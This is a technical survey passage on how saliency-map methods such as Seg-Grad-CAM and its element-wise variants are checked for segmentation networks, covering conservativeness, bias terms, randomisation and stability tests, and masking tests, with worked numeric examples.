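Hasany and colleagues compared Seg-Grad-CAM and Seg-XRes-CAM maps, taken from the bottlenecks of three networks, with maps from RISE. One network was for everyday photographs and two were for abdominal CT scans. RISE masks the image at random, here 2,000 times per explanation, and gives more weight to masks that preserve the prediction. In four examples, Seg-Grad-CAM's maps corresponded poorly to the region they were meant to explain, while Seg-XRes-CAM's were more localized and looked closer to RISE's. Agreement with RISE is better evidence than agreement with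 an object's outline, because RISE measures how the network responds when parts of the image are missing. However, four examples judged by eye are a small sample.

Hasany and colleagues also ran a small masking test of the two kinds of pooling. They kept only the parts of the image where the map exceeded 0.2, ran the network again, and used the Dice score (twice the overlap of two areas divided by the sum of their sizes) to measure how much of the region's prediction survived. Max pooling kept more of the image and scored higher, and in one example mean pooling failed completely. Leaving out negative gradients may be part of the reason, because it inflates the map and puts more of the image above the threshold. They find max pooling more reliable, but keeping more of the image makes it easier to preserve the prediction. They also concede that their explanations tend to be too fine to reproduce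 the prediction on their own, and that the user has to choose the layer, the kind of pooling and the window size.

Rheude, Wirtz and colleagues (2024) independently developed nearly the same method in *Leveraging CAM Algorithms for Explaining Medical Semantic Segmentation*. Their Seg-HiRes-Grad-CAM leaves out the pooling, so there is no window to choose. They trained U-Nets on Cityscapes, dental X-rays and kidney scans, and again compared heatmaps by eye. For the cars in a street scene, Seg-Grad-CAM also highlighted sky, trees and parts of the street, while Seg-HiRes-Grad-CAM highlighted only pixels related to the cars. The difference between the methods was greater for a wisdom tooth and a kidney tumour.

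Rheude and colleagues count highlighted sky and trees as inaccuracies. Vinogradova and colleagues had earlier seen a tree highlighted in a map for sky and thought it might reveal how the network uses context. The maps alone can't show which interpretation is right. Rheude and colleagues leave for future work a quantitative test that retrains the network on images without the highlighted pixels. They also warn that wrongly segmented pixels make the maps less explainable, which is a drawback for engineers, who mostly want explanations for the pixels that the network got wrong.

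Sakib and colleagues say that only visual comparison supported Seg-Grad-CAM and Seg-XRes-CAM, with no direct test by intervention. This is slightly unfair to Hasany and colleagues, who did run a masking test, though only on a few sample images and mainly to choose a pooling method.

Some of the visual improvement comes from the network's design and would appear whatever the network had learned. In an original-style U-Net with four pooling steps, the decoder's windows are small, so each output pixel receives information from at most 5×5 cells of the bottleneck. If the convolutions preserve the size of the maps, a 512×1024 frame has 32×64 such cells, or 2,048, and the gradient for a single pixel is exactly zero at all but 25 of them. An element-wise map will therefore be compact and close to the pixel, while Seg-Grad-CAM can highlight any of the 2,048 cells. The element-wise map is correct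 on this point, because the other cells have no influence on the pixel through the decoder.

But enlarging the map can misplace evidence, as it did with HiResCAM. Each bottleneck cell draws on a square of the image 140 pixels wide, but the heatmap shows the cell as a square only 16 pixels wide. A hedge 50 pixels from the pavement can therefore raise the activation of a cell that the heatmap draws on the pavement. The engineer would see a bright patch on the pavement and might conclude that its surface was the cause.

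### Conservativeness, pixel by pixel

Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues replace the comparison of pictures with a numerical condition. Let $L^c_{ij,rs}$ be the contribution of location $(i,j)$ in the chosen layer to the logit of class $c$ at output pixel $(r,s)$. Every output pixel then has a map of its own, and the method is conservative at pixel level if

$$\sum_{i,j} L^c_{ij,rs} = y^c_{rs} \quad \text{for every output pixel } (r,s).$$

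The map for a region is the sum of its pixels' maps:

$$L^c_{ij} = \sum_{(r,s) \in M} L^c_{ij,rs}.$$

The class-level condition requires that the total of each pixel's map, placed at that pixel's output position, reproduce the logit map within the region. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues treat the two conditions as equivalent, which they are if one checks each position separately, but comparing only the grand totals is a weaker test. In the four-pixel example, Seg-Grad-CAM's map for each pixel adds up to 1.75, which matches none of the logits (5, 2, −2 and 2), but the four totals sum to 7, as do the logits. A developer who checked only the sum for the whole image would accept a method that gives the wrong total for every pixel.

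All four published methods examined fail the condition. Seg-Grad-CAM fails because it averages the gradient, and Seg-XRes-CAM because it pools it. Seg-XRes-CAM's failure is less severe when the pooling window is small, and the objection to pooling no longer applies when the window is a single location and there is no clipping.

The other two methods don't use gradients. *Relevance-CAM* (2021), which aims to give useful maps at intermediate and even shallow layers, takes its coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, adding up each channel's relevance over all locations. The relevance adds up to the score, but it already includes the activations, and the method then multiplies by them again. In the four-pixel example, the simplest relevance rule gives channel 1 a relevance of 6 for the first pixel's logit and channel 2 a relevance of −1, which add up to the logit of 5. Using 6 and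 −1 as coefficients produces the map (17, 6, −2, 10), which adds up to 31 instead of 5. *Score-CAM* (2019) fails because, as with classifiers, nothing makes its map add up to the logit.

Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues illustrate the problem with a map for the class Road Marks in a driving scene, computed at the second convolution of the network that receives 25 colour bands. With Seg-Grad-CAM's averaged gradient, nearly every pixel appears to contribute, which they call counterintuitive. When they keep a separate gradient for each location, the map becomes much more selective. The four-pixel example shows why averaging gives the first result. An early channel may respond to edges or texture anywhere in the scene, and weighting the whole channel by a single coefficient includes all of those responses in the map, whether or not the Road Marks prediction depends on them.

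The second map also looks more convincing, but Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues warn that looking more reasonable does not show that a map is conservative. They also doubt that the corrected method is conservative. Kim and colleagues derived element-wise weighting for classifiers from a first-order approximation, and Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues argue that this approximation does not generally hold in segmentation networks, because these contain max-pooling and concatenation layers. U-Nets use both, so the objection would rule out element-wise maps for most of the network.

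### Do max pooling and concatenation break the sum?

One can check this objection against an exact result. In Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, the starting point is a ReLU network without biases. If one doubles every input to such a network, every weighted sum doubles, every ReLU output doubles, and so does the score. In symbols, $f(kx) = k f(x)$ for any positive $k$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $k$ and setting $k = 1$ gives

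$$f(x) = \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \, x_i .$$

The products of gradient and input therefore add up to the score exactly, however many layers there are. Biases spoil this, since they stay the same when the input doubles. Srinivas and Fleuret treat them as additional inputs, which restores the identity:

$$f = \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \, x_i + \sum_n \frac{\partial f}{\partial b_n} \, b_n .$$

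*Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (Grabska-Barwińska, 2020) extends the formula to hidden layers. The activations of the chosen layer replace the inputs, and only the biases of later layers remain in the second sum.

Max pooling also has the doubling property, because the largest of four doubled numbers is twice the largest of the originals. In *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) prove this for all pooling that averages values or selects them by rank, and note that a skip connection can be written as a matrix multiplication. *Attribution Mask* (2021) also treats max pooling as a locally linear layer with no bias. Concatenation only places channels side by side. Neither max pooling nor concatenation adds a constant, so neither can make the map's sum differ from the logit. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues are mistaken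 on this point, but their conclusion that element-wise maps generally don't sum to the logit is correct for other reasons.

A small U-Net shows where the difference comes from. Suppose a first-level channel has an activation of 3 at a pavement pixel and 5 at a hedge pixel next to it. Max pooling keeps the 5. The bottleneck has a weight of 1 and a bias of −1, so its activation is 4. The decoder upsamples this 4 to the pavement pixel and concatenates it with the 3 from the skip connection. The last layer weights them by 0.5 and 1 and has a bias of −1, so the pavement pixel's logit for vegetation is $0.5 \times 4 + 1 \times 3 - 1 = 4$.

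| Layer of the map | Sum of gradient × activation | Later biases | Skip connection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First level | 3 + 2.5 = 5.5 | −1.5 | | 4 |
| Bottleneck | 2 | −1 | 3 | 4 |

At the first level, the map gives the pavement 3 and the hedge 2.5, for a total of 5.5. Accounting for the later biases brings this to exactly 4, even though the signal has passed through max pooling and concatenation. At the bottleneck, the map contains a single value, 2. The biases contribute −1, and the remaining 3 bypassed the bottleneck, so the total is again 4.

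Like ReLUs, max pooling can make a location's value in the map differ from the effect of removing that location. If the engineer removes the hedge by setting its activation to zero, the pooling step passes on the pavement's 3 instead, the bottleneck's activation falls to 2, and the logit drops from 4 to 3. The loss is only 1, although the hedge's value in the map was 2.5. For the pavement pixel, the map's value of 3 equals the loss from removing it.

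### What bypasses the bottleneck

The hidden-layer formula has a condition that many classifiers meet without anyone having to think about it: every path from the image to the score must pass through the chosen layer. In a U-Net, most layers fail this condition. The shortest skip connection leaves after the first two convolutions and rejoins the network in the last stage of the decoder, so it bypasses everything between those points. The complete formula for a layer in between is

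$$y^c_{rs} = \sum_{\text{layer}} \frac{\partial y^c_{rs}}{\partial A} A + \sum_{\text{skips}} \frac{\partial y^c_{rs}}{\partial S} S + \text{bias terms},$$

where $S$ stands for the activations that skip connections carry past the layer. A map of the layer shows only the first sum.

The bottleneck is the worst case because all the skip connections bypass it, and it is also where Seg-Grad-CAM and its successors usually take their maps. Vinogradova and colleagues found it more informative than layers near the end of the decoder. That may well be true for questions about context, since the wide view of the scene passes through the bottleneck. In the miniature network, however, the bottleneck map omits the largest contribution, which came from the pavement's own surface. If the error occurs because pavement and leaves look alike in the sensor data, much of the evidence may travel through the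 skip connections, and an engineer who studied only the bottleneck would miss it.

A second map can cover the skip connections, but its gradient must follow only the skip route. The ordinary gradient at the first level covers both the skip route and the route through the bottleneck. In the miniature network, it includes the hedge's 2.5, most of which is the same evidence that appears as 2 at the bottleneck, so adding the two ordinary maps would count that evidence twice.

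The road-marks map avoids this omission because Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues computed it at the second convolution, whose output the shortest skip connection copies to the final block. The skip connection and the route through the deeper layers both start from that output, so every path passes through it. Without clipping, the element-wise version of the map differs from the logits only by the bias terms of the later layers. Every path also passes through the few convolutions after the skip connection rejoins, but a map computed there can show little beyond the pixel's immediate surroundings.

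### How much the biases matter

Kim and colleagues reported that the constant they dropped was insignificant, which is plausible for their classifier. Grabska-Barwińska surveyed more than 20 image classifiers and found that setting the biases to zero ruined most of the modern ones. The exceptions were six older networks, including VGG-16, which Kim and colleagues used. The two groups differed in batch normalization, a step that rescales and shifts activations using averages collected during training. Those averages act as biases in the trained network, and Srinivas and Fleuret observe that these implicit biases are often much larger than the explicit ones.

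With batch normalization, the gap can be very large. Grabska-Barwińska computed element-wise maps at 18 points in a ResNet-50 for a photograph of a gazelle, whose logit was 18.3. The maps' sums were far from this value, and at many layers they were negative. She then gradually removed the network's biases and retrained it to match its original outputs, which recovered more than 99% of its performance. The new logit was 20.2, and the map at every layer summed to that value. These results are for a classifier. The original U-Net has no batch normalization, though many later versions do. For a segmentation network, a developer can measure the gap by subtracting the map's sum from the logit at any layer that no connection bypasses.

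The map can in principle include the biases. A convolutional layer applies each bias at every position, and the bias's gradient differs between positions, so its contributions also have locations in the image. Srinivas and Fleuret add up maps of this kind in a method called FullGrad, but they first take absolute values and rescale each map, so the total no longer equals the score. They also prove that no saliency map can both account completely for the output and depend only on the linear function that the network applies near the given image. Even a linear model with $D$ inputs has $D$ weights and one bias, which is one more number than a map with $D$ values can hold. It seems more honest to report the bias contribution separately, as a part of the score that doesn't belong to any place in the scene.

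Developers can also train the network without bias terms from the start. Hesse and colleagues did so with three classifiers on ImageNet, counting an answer as correct if the right class was among the top five predictions.

| Accuracy (top five) | With biases | Without biases |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% |
| VGG-16 | 90.44% | 90.25% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% |

The loss is small, and removing the biases has a benefit that would be useful on the road. Halving the contrast of the normalized image halves all the logits of a bias-free network, so their order stays the same. Lower contrast sharply reduced the accuracy of an ordinary AlexNet but did not change that of the bias-free version. Hesse and colleagues extend the argument about contrast to segmentation, but their experiments are on classifiers and medical survey data. They advise developers to check first whether a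 network can do without its biases, since without them it always outputs a score of zero for every class when the input is all zeros.

It is less clear whether exact sums produce better explanations. Grabska-Barwińska tested maps by removing pixels in order of importance until the classifier's prediction changed. In the bias-free ResNet-50, the signed maps were more accurate, but the best saliency maps she could obtain were no better than before, and she concluded that a complete sum is not essential for interpretability. However, her test measures only whether a map ranks the right pixels highest, not whether its values are comparable between networks.

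## Randomisation and stability tests

Besides checking whether a map's values add up, which tests its formula, researchers can test a saliency method by experiment. They change the network or the image and see whether the heatmap responds as it should. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) began with an edge detector, a classical filter that marks sharp transitions in an image. The filter involves no trained network, so it can't explain one, yet its output closely resembled the heatmaps that some saliency methods produced for a classifier. Someone who sees a bird's outline in a heatmap may conclude that the network relied on the bird, but the outline might appear regardless of what the network had learned.

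Adebayo and colleagues compare the saliency map from a trained network with the map from a network that has learned nothing useful, either because its weights were replaced with random numbers or because it was trained on shuffled labels. If the two maps look the same, the method is insensitive to what the network learned, and an engineer can't use it for debugging.

### Replacing the weights with random numbers

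The tester computes a map for an image with the trained network, then replaces the weights of the layer closest to the output with random numbers and computes the map again. They randomise the layer below as well, and so on down to the input, comparing each new map with the original. In a variant, they randomise one layer at a time and leave the others as trained, to isolate each layer's effect.

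Adebayo and colleagues randomised Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, in 17 blocks. They also tested two small networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). They measured the similarity between maps in four ways. The first two were Spearman rank correlations, which compare how two maps rank the pixels, one using signed values and the other absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares brightness and pattern in small windows, and the fourth compares the directions of edges. To calibrate these measures, they compared gradient maps for 50 images against random noise, and all four averages were within 0.002 of zero.

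| Method | How it works | Effect of random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Derivative of the class score for each pixel | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Channels weighted by averaged gradients | Map changes |
| Guided Backpropagation | Gradient, with negative values set to zero at every ReLU on the way back | No change |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM multiplied by Guided Backpropagation | No change |
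| Gradient × input | Gradient multiplied by the pixel's value | Signs change, outlines remain |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients averaged on the way from a baseline image to the real one, then multiplied by the difference between the two | Signs change, outlines remain |

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" concludes that the gradient and Grad-CAM pass its randomisation tests, and that Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail. One of its examples is an X-ray from a contest to estimate children's ages from their bones. The Guided Backpropagation map from a trained network was virtually indistinguishable from the map of a network whose weights were all random, so a radiologist could not have told from either map whether the network had been trained.

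Grad-CAM passes less clearly on some measures than on others. For Inception v3, its SSIM values were among the highest, close to those of the two failing methods, so by this measure its maps changed little. One possible reason is that SSIM reaches its maximum of 1 wherever both maps are blank, and Grad-CAM's final ReLU can leave much of a map blank.

The results for the two methods in the last rows of the table can depend heavily on the measure. After several blocks were randomised, the bird was still recognizable in their maps, and the rank correlation of absolute values remained high. With signed values, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The network therefore mostly affected the signs of the values in these maps, and many published heatmaps leave the signs out.

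Adebayo and colleagues give two causes for the outlines that survive randomisation. First, when a method multiplies the gradient by the image, the image's own structure dominates the result. They confirmed this by multiplying an image by random numbers instead of gradients. Second, convolution itself can produce outlines. In a network with a single 3×3 convolution, a ReLU and a sum, the gradient at a pixel depends only on the filter and on which of the nine surrounding ReLUs are active. The pattern of active ReLUs stays the same across a uniform area and changes at an edge, and the gradient changes with it, so an outline appears even if the filter is random.

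### Training on shuffled labels

For the other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 7 might be labelled 2, and trained the network until it predicted the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training images. Since the labels no longer had anything to do with the images, the network could only memorise them, and it did no better than chance on new images. They then compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels, using the same test images. They ran this test only on MNIST and Fashion MNIST.

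The gradient maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM's became more disconnected. Guided Backpropagation's maps changed too, but still gave positive values to most of the digit. With gradient × input and integrated gradients, many values changed sign while the digit remained clearly visible. Adebayo and colleagues think an analyst could easily mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation, even though the network that produced it can't recognize digits.

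### Does the verdict belong to the method or to the task?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the images used in these tests could make even a good method fail. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so even a random network may respond to it. Correct maps of the random and trained networks would then both highlight the digit, and their similarity would not show whether the saliency method is good. Yona and Greenfeld suspect a similar effect in ImageNet, where the labelled object is often alone and centred.

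They therefore designed tasks in which trained and untrained networks should respond to different things. In one, they added a rectangle or an empty circle to some MNIST images, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape. Both networks reached 99% accuracy. In another task, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the photograph from one group of classes determined the label. A classifier trained on these pairs reached about 77% accuracy. In the examples they show, Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted the relevant object for the trained networks, but both objects for an untrained network.

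So Guided Backpropagation does respond to the weights in some circumstances. A user would still have been misled in the bone-age example, but a failure on one data set can't rule out a method everywhere. Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that if both methods pass on suitable tasks, the test may be too weak to help anyone choose between them. Street scenes contain many objects at once, which makes them more like the redesigned tasks than like MNIST.

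Randomisation test results also depend on the kind of data. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) computed integrated gradients with and without the final multiplication by the input. On images, omitting the multiplication roughly halved the SSIM, and the maps looked random from the third randomised layer onwards. On text, both versions were sensitive to the weights. The researchers recommend always comparing the two versions to see how much of a map's structure comes from the input.

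Their result is also relevant to class activation maps. Element-wise weighting multiplies by the activations, much as integrated gradients multiplies by the input. Randomising only the layers above the chosen layer leaves that layer's activations unchanged, so the map may keep the shapes they contain. This is most likely at an early layer, where the activations still follow the edges in the scene.

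### Problems with the measurement

A more technical criticism comes from Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They begin with SSIM, which for two windows $A$ and $B$ is the product of two factors, one for brightness and one for pattern. The pattern factor is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2},$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances within the windows, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C_2$ is a small constant. If the maps consist of unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the factor. The test counts low similarity as a good result. A program that ignored the network and drew fresh random noise every time would therefore get an excellent score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks have much in common with noise, so part of their success in this test may come from the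 noise and not from any sensitivity to the weights.

Binder and colleagues also show that randomising from the top leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. They give three reasons:

- If the lower layers don't respond to part of the image, no layer above them can respond to it either, whatever its weights. In a VGG-16 network with random weights above layer 12, a lake and an area of grass that had been irrelevant before stayed irrelevant.
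- Strong activations usually remain influential. Suppose a unit receives two equally large groups of activations, and those in one group are at least ten times as strong as those in the other. Under random weights, if the strong group's total is positive, the weak group's total exceeds it in only about 3% of cases.
- Skip connections carry signals past the randomised layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late convolution in a ResNet-34, the 1,000 class scores before and after were clearly correlated, and the relevance maps hardly changed.

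In all three cases a correct map ought to stay partly the same, and a method whose map changed more would be less faithful. This may explain why two kinds of test conflict. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation do badly on randomisation tests, but Binder and colleagues found that they are clearly better than the gradient at identifying the regions that most reduce a classifier's score when blurred. Binder and colleagues accept that a map should respond to the weights, but they object to ranking methods by how much their maps respond, and would use the test only to check whether a map responds at all.

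Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues add a simpler reason why a map may stay the same after randomisation. Networks are often larger than they need to be, and unless developers have pruned them, some layers may contribute very little to the output. Randomising such a layer barely changes the output, so the map should hardly change either. A tester can allow for this by recording how much the logits change at each step. An unchanged map is suspicious if the logits change completely, but not if they stay the same.

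Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the test in two ways. They averaged each map over 50 slightly perturbed copies of the image before comparing it, to reduce the advantage of noisy methods. They also randomised the network from the bottom up, which disrupts the early activations straight away. Gradient-based methods then did worse. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only a little, from about 0.38 to 0.34 in a VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 in a ResNet-18.

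Their other version does without similarity altogether. It measures the entropy $\xi$ of a map, which is low when most pixels have similar values and high when the values are spread evenly over a wide range. The score is the relative increase after randomising the whole network,

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)},$$

where $e$ is the map from the trained network and $\hat e$ the map from the random one. The assumption is that a random network should produce a more disordered map. A program that draws random noise should score about zero here, since its maps are equally disordered in both cases.

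The rankings changed a great deal. Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient and its smoothed version, SmoothGrad, the reverse of the order that Adebayo and colleagues had reported. In some settings, Grad-CAM ranked slightly below random noise. No method was best on every network and data set. Hedström and colleagues also evaluated the tests themselves, checking whether scores stayed stable under minor disturbances and reacted to serious ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69, and the entropy version between 0.55 and 0.74. The revised tests are usually somewhat more reliable, but not reliable enough to rank methods whose scores are close.

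The maps from all ten methods changed to some degree, so Hedström and colleagues say that all ten methods, including Guided Backpropagation, pass the yes-or-no version of the test. Adebayo and colleagues had asked for maps that "differ substantially", without naming a threshold. Whether Guided Backpropagation passes therefore depends partly on the threshold chosen. The finding that Grad-CAM passes has held up better than the inference that it is one of the best methods.

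### Object detectors

An object detector draws boxes around objects and labels them, so its task is closer to driving than a classifier's is. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) tested three detectors trained on everyday photographs: Faster R-CNN, SSD and EfficientDet-D0. It used Guided Backpropagation, integrated gradients and a smoothed version of each to explain the detectors' outputs, but did not include Grad-CAM.

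Padmanabhan and colleagues judged the maps of the randomised networks by eye on six criteria, such as whether the map behaved like an edge detector or still highlighted only the object in question. EfficientDet reached the highest possible score, 7, with all four saliency methods, and SSD scored 5 with all four. Faster R-CNN scored 5 with integrated gradients but only 1 with Guided Backpropagation, whose maps showed a checkerboard pattern that persisted after randomisation and kept SSIM high. They conclude that the result depends more on the detector than on the saliency method.

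They also mention a more specific explanation for Guided Backpropagation's high score. The method differs from the plain gradient only at ReLUs, and EfficientDet has none, so the test was in effect scoring the plain gradient, which had already passed the test on classifiers. The score therefore gives no reason to trust Guided Backpropagation in a network with ReLUs.

The rest of the evidence is limited. Padmanabhan and colleagues used 15 images for the weight test and give conflicting results. They write in one place that every method passed it, and in another that SSD's maps were insensitive to the weights and that only EfficientDet passed both tests. But they ran the shuffled-label test only on an SSD detector, trained on sonar images of marine debris, and reported that no method failed it. For some objects, the maps differed only in intensity and texture.

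### Running the tests on a segmentation network

All these experiments used classifiers or detectors, so the fact that Grad-CAM passed does not guarantee that Seg-Grad-CAM and its successors would. Repeating the tests on a U-Net also requires accounting for its structure, or the similarity scores will be misleading.

Skip connections are the main difficulty. In the miniature U-Net of the previous section, the logit of the pavement pixel was 4, and the first-level map gave the pavement 3 and the hedge 2.5. Suppose randomising the bottleneck changes its weight from 1 to −1. The bottleneck's activation falls to zero and the logit drops to 2. The hedge's value correctly falls to 0, while the pavement's stays at 3 because that evidence passes through the skip connection and not the bottleneck. A test that gives higher scores to maps that change more would therefore score this map too low, even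 though it is correct.

Blank areas can inflate the similarity between a trained network's map and a random network's. At the bottleneck of a U-Net with four pooling steps, an element-wise map for a single pixel can be nonzero in at most 25 of 2,048 cells, whatever the weights. The two maps would therefore match exactly in the other 2,023 cells, and comparing the whole maps would give a high similarity score. The tester would need to restrict the comparison to the cells that can influence the pixel.

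Shuffling labels is also harder. If a tester randomly swapped the label masks of different street scenes, the network could still learn that the road is usually at the bottom and the sky at the top. Because that pattern is real, the network's saliency maps might reasonably resemble those of a properly trained one. Shuffling the labels pixel by pixel would remove the pattern, but the network would then have to memorise half a million arbitrary labels per frame.

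### Shifting the input by a constant

Stability tests do the opposite of randomisation tests by checking that the map stays the same when nothing relevant has changed. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) propose a strict version, called input invariance, in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*. They add a constant to the input and adjust the network so that its output stays exactly the same. Padmanabhan and colleagues summarise the requirement by saying that a map should respond to a transformation of the input only as the network does.

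For example, suppose a unit has two inputs, a pavement pixel with value 3 and a hedge pixel with value 1, and its score is 2 × pavement − hedge. A second network receives the same image with 3 subtracted from every pixel, as might happen if the software subtracts the average brightness first. It has the same weights, but adds a bias of 3 to make up for the shift.

| | Original network | Shifted network |
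|---|---|---|
| Pavement, hedge | 3, 1 | 0, −2 |
| Bias | 0 | 3 |
| Score | 5 | 5 |
| Gradient | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |
| Gradient × input | (6, −1) | (0, 2) |

The two networks give the same score for every possible scene. Their gradients are also the same, so the gradient method passes the test. Gradient × input fails because it attributes the score to the pavement in one network and to the hedge in the other, so an engineer could draw opposite conclusions about them.

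The failure arises partly because zero means different things in the two networks. In the original network, a pixel value of zero is black, so the map describes the evidence relative to a black image. In the shifted network, zero is a medium grey. Both comparisons are valid, but the map doesn't show which one was used. Integrated gradients has an explicit baseline, so the user can correct for the shift. Moving the baseline with the image, from 0 to −3, gives both networks (6, −1) again, while leaving it at zero gives them different maps.

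Class activation maps at a hidden layer pass this test without such care. The new bias cancels the shift in the first layer, so all later activations and gradients are the same in both networks. (If the first layer is convolutional, the padding around the image has to shift too.) Grad-CAM and element-wise weighting use only those activations and gradients, so they produce the same maps for both networks.

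### Small changes chosen to mislead

An adversarial example is an image with a small, deliberately chosen change that leads a network to the wrong answer. According to Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues, Dieter and Zisgen (2023) used such images to test layer-wise relevance propagation and found that it failed to explain the network's decisions for both the original and the altered images. If so, fragility is not the only problem, because the maps were unreliable even on unaltered images.

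Other attacks target the map itself. Kokhlikyan and colleagues cite work by Dombrowski and others, who changed explanations by altering the image almost imperceptibly. Gipiškis reports that attackers can also alter the explanations of segmentation networks at will. In an accident investigation, a sensible-looking map therefore does not prove that the recorded frame is free of tampering.

Maps can be this fragile because gradients in a ReLU network jump when a unit switches on or off. In the earlier example, the score was $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 3)$. If $a$ and $b$ are both 1.51, the score is 0.02 and the element-wise map is (1.51, 1.51). If both drop to 1.49, the score only falls to 0, but the map becomes (0, 0). A deep network contains many such units, and an attacker can look for a small change that switches the right ones. Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that replacing ReLU and max pooling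 with smoother functions made the maps better at predicting how the score responds to small changes in the image. However, if a developer makes this replacement only to get better maps, those maps describe a slightly different network from the one in the car.

Stability alone, however, is weak evidence that a saliency map explains the network, because an edge detector is very stable and explains nothing about it. Kokhlikyan and colleagues also measured how far integrated gradients changed under small perturbations of ten images. The average was 0.29 for the trained Inception network and 0.32 after they randomised all of its layers, so the measure barely distinguished the trained network from the randomised one.

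### Passing the tests with a wrong map

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes sensitivity to the model's weights as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation.

The review (2022) presents the weight test as a sanity check for that reason. Grad-CAM, for example, passes the weight and label tests on classifiers and is unaffected by the constant shift, but its values generally don't add up to the score because it averages gradients.

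The four-pixel example from the previous section shows how a method can pass a randomisation test and still be wrong. In that example, Seg-Grad-CAM explained the logit of pixel 1 in a network whose last layer had weights of 2 and −1. A tester could replace these weights with −1 and 1.

| Seg-Grad-CAM map for pixel 1, before clipping | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights (2, −1) | 1.25 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
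| Random weights (−1, 1) | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |

Pixels 1 and 3 swap places as the highest- and lowest-valued pixels, so the method responds to the weights. But both maps assign values to pixels 2 and 3, which cannot affect the logit of pixel 1 under any weights. The test cannot detect this error because it compares the maps only with each other, not with the calculation they are supposed to explain.

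A designer can also modify a method until it passes the randomisation tests. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies gradient × input and relevance propagation to use the gradients of all the classes' logits and make the classes compete for each pixel. Considering the other classes is sensible, but the paper claims only that the change "possibly" improves map quality.

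For segmentation, the easiest way to pass randomisation and stability tests is to use the vegetation logits as the heatmap, although they only repeat the predicted label. The logits change when the weights are randomised or the network is trained on shuffled labels, and they stay the same when a constant is added to the input and the bias is adjusted to cancel it.

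## Masking the image to test whether highlighted pixels matter

A more direct way to check a saliency map is to alter the pixels it ranks highest and see how the prediction changes. For example, an engineer could paint the hedge grey in the image and see whether the network still mislabels the pavement. This checks the map against the network's behaviour, whereas randomisation tests only compare maps with each other.

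In a deletion test, the tester masks the highest-ranked pixels, usually with a uniform colour, and records how far the score falls. A large fall supports the map's ranking. In an insertion test, the tester starts from a blank or blurred image, adds the highest-ranked pixels and records how far the score rises. Testers often run these tests in steps, from the highest-ranked pixel to the lowest, and plot the score after each step. In a sufficiency test, the tester keeps one region, removes everything else and checks whether the prediction stays the same.

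Deletion and insertion tests can produce opposite results even when the saliency map is correct. Suppose the pavement's own surface and the hedge beside it can both contribute to a network labelling the pavement as vegetation. In one network either feature is enough, and in another both are necessary.

| Vegetation score when visible | Both | Surface only | Hedge only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
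| Either is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both are necessary | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Masking the hedge doesn't change the first network's score, even though adding the hedge to a blank image produces the full score. The second network loses its whole score when the hedge is masked, but adding the hedge to a blank image has no effect. So an engineer who masks the hedge and sees no change can't conclude that the hedge is harmless, because it might cause the same error beside a different pavement.

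### Images unlike any the network has seen

The main objection to masking is that a grey rectangle in the middle of a street looks like nothing in the training images. The score may fall because the mask removed pixels the network relied on, or because the mask's flat colour and sharp edges disrupted its prediction. A simple precaution is to also mask randomly chosen areas of the same size and shape, and count only how much further the score falls when the highlighted pixels are masked.

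A more thorough answer is ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which Sakib and colleagues credit to Hooker and others. The tester computes a saliency map for every image in the data set, masks the highest-ranked pixels in each, and trains a new network on the masked images so that the masks are no longer unfamiliar input. If the new network is still much less accurate than the original, the masked pixels carried information that the rest of the image could not replace.

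However, ROAR measures a different network from the one under investigation. Suppose the original network relied entirely on hedges, although it could have used the surface equally well. A faithful map would highlight the hedges. When the tester masks them and trains a new network, that network learns to use the surface and loses no accuracy, so the faithful map gets a poor score.

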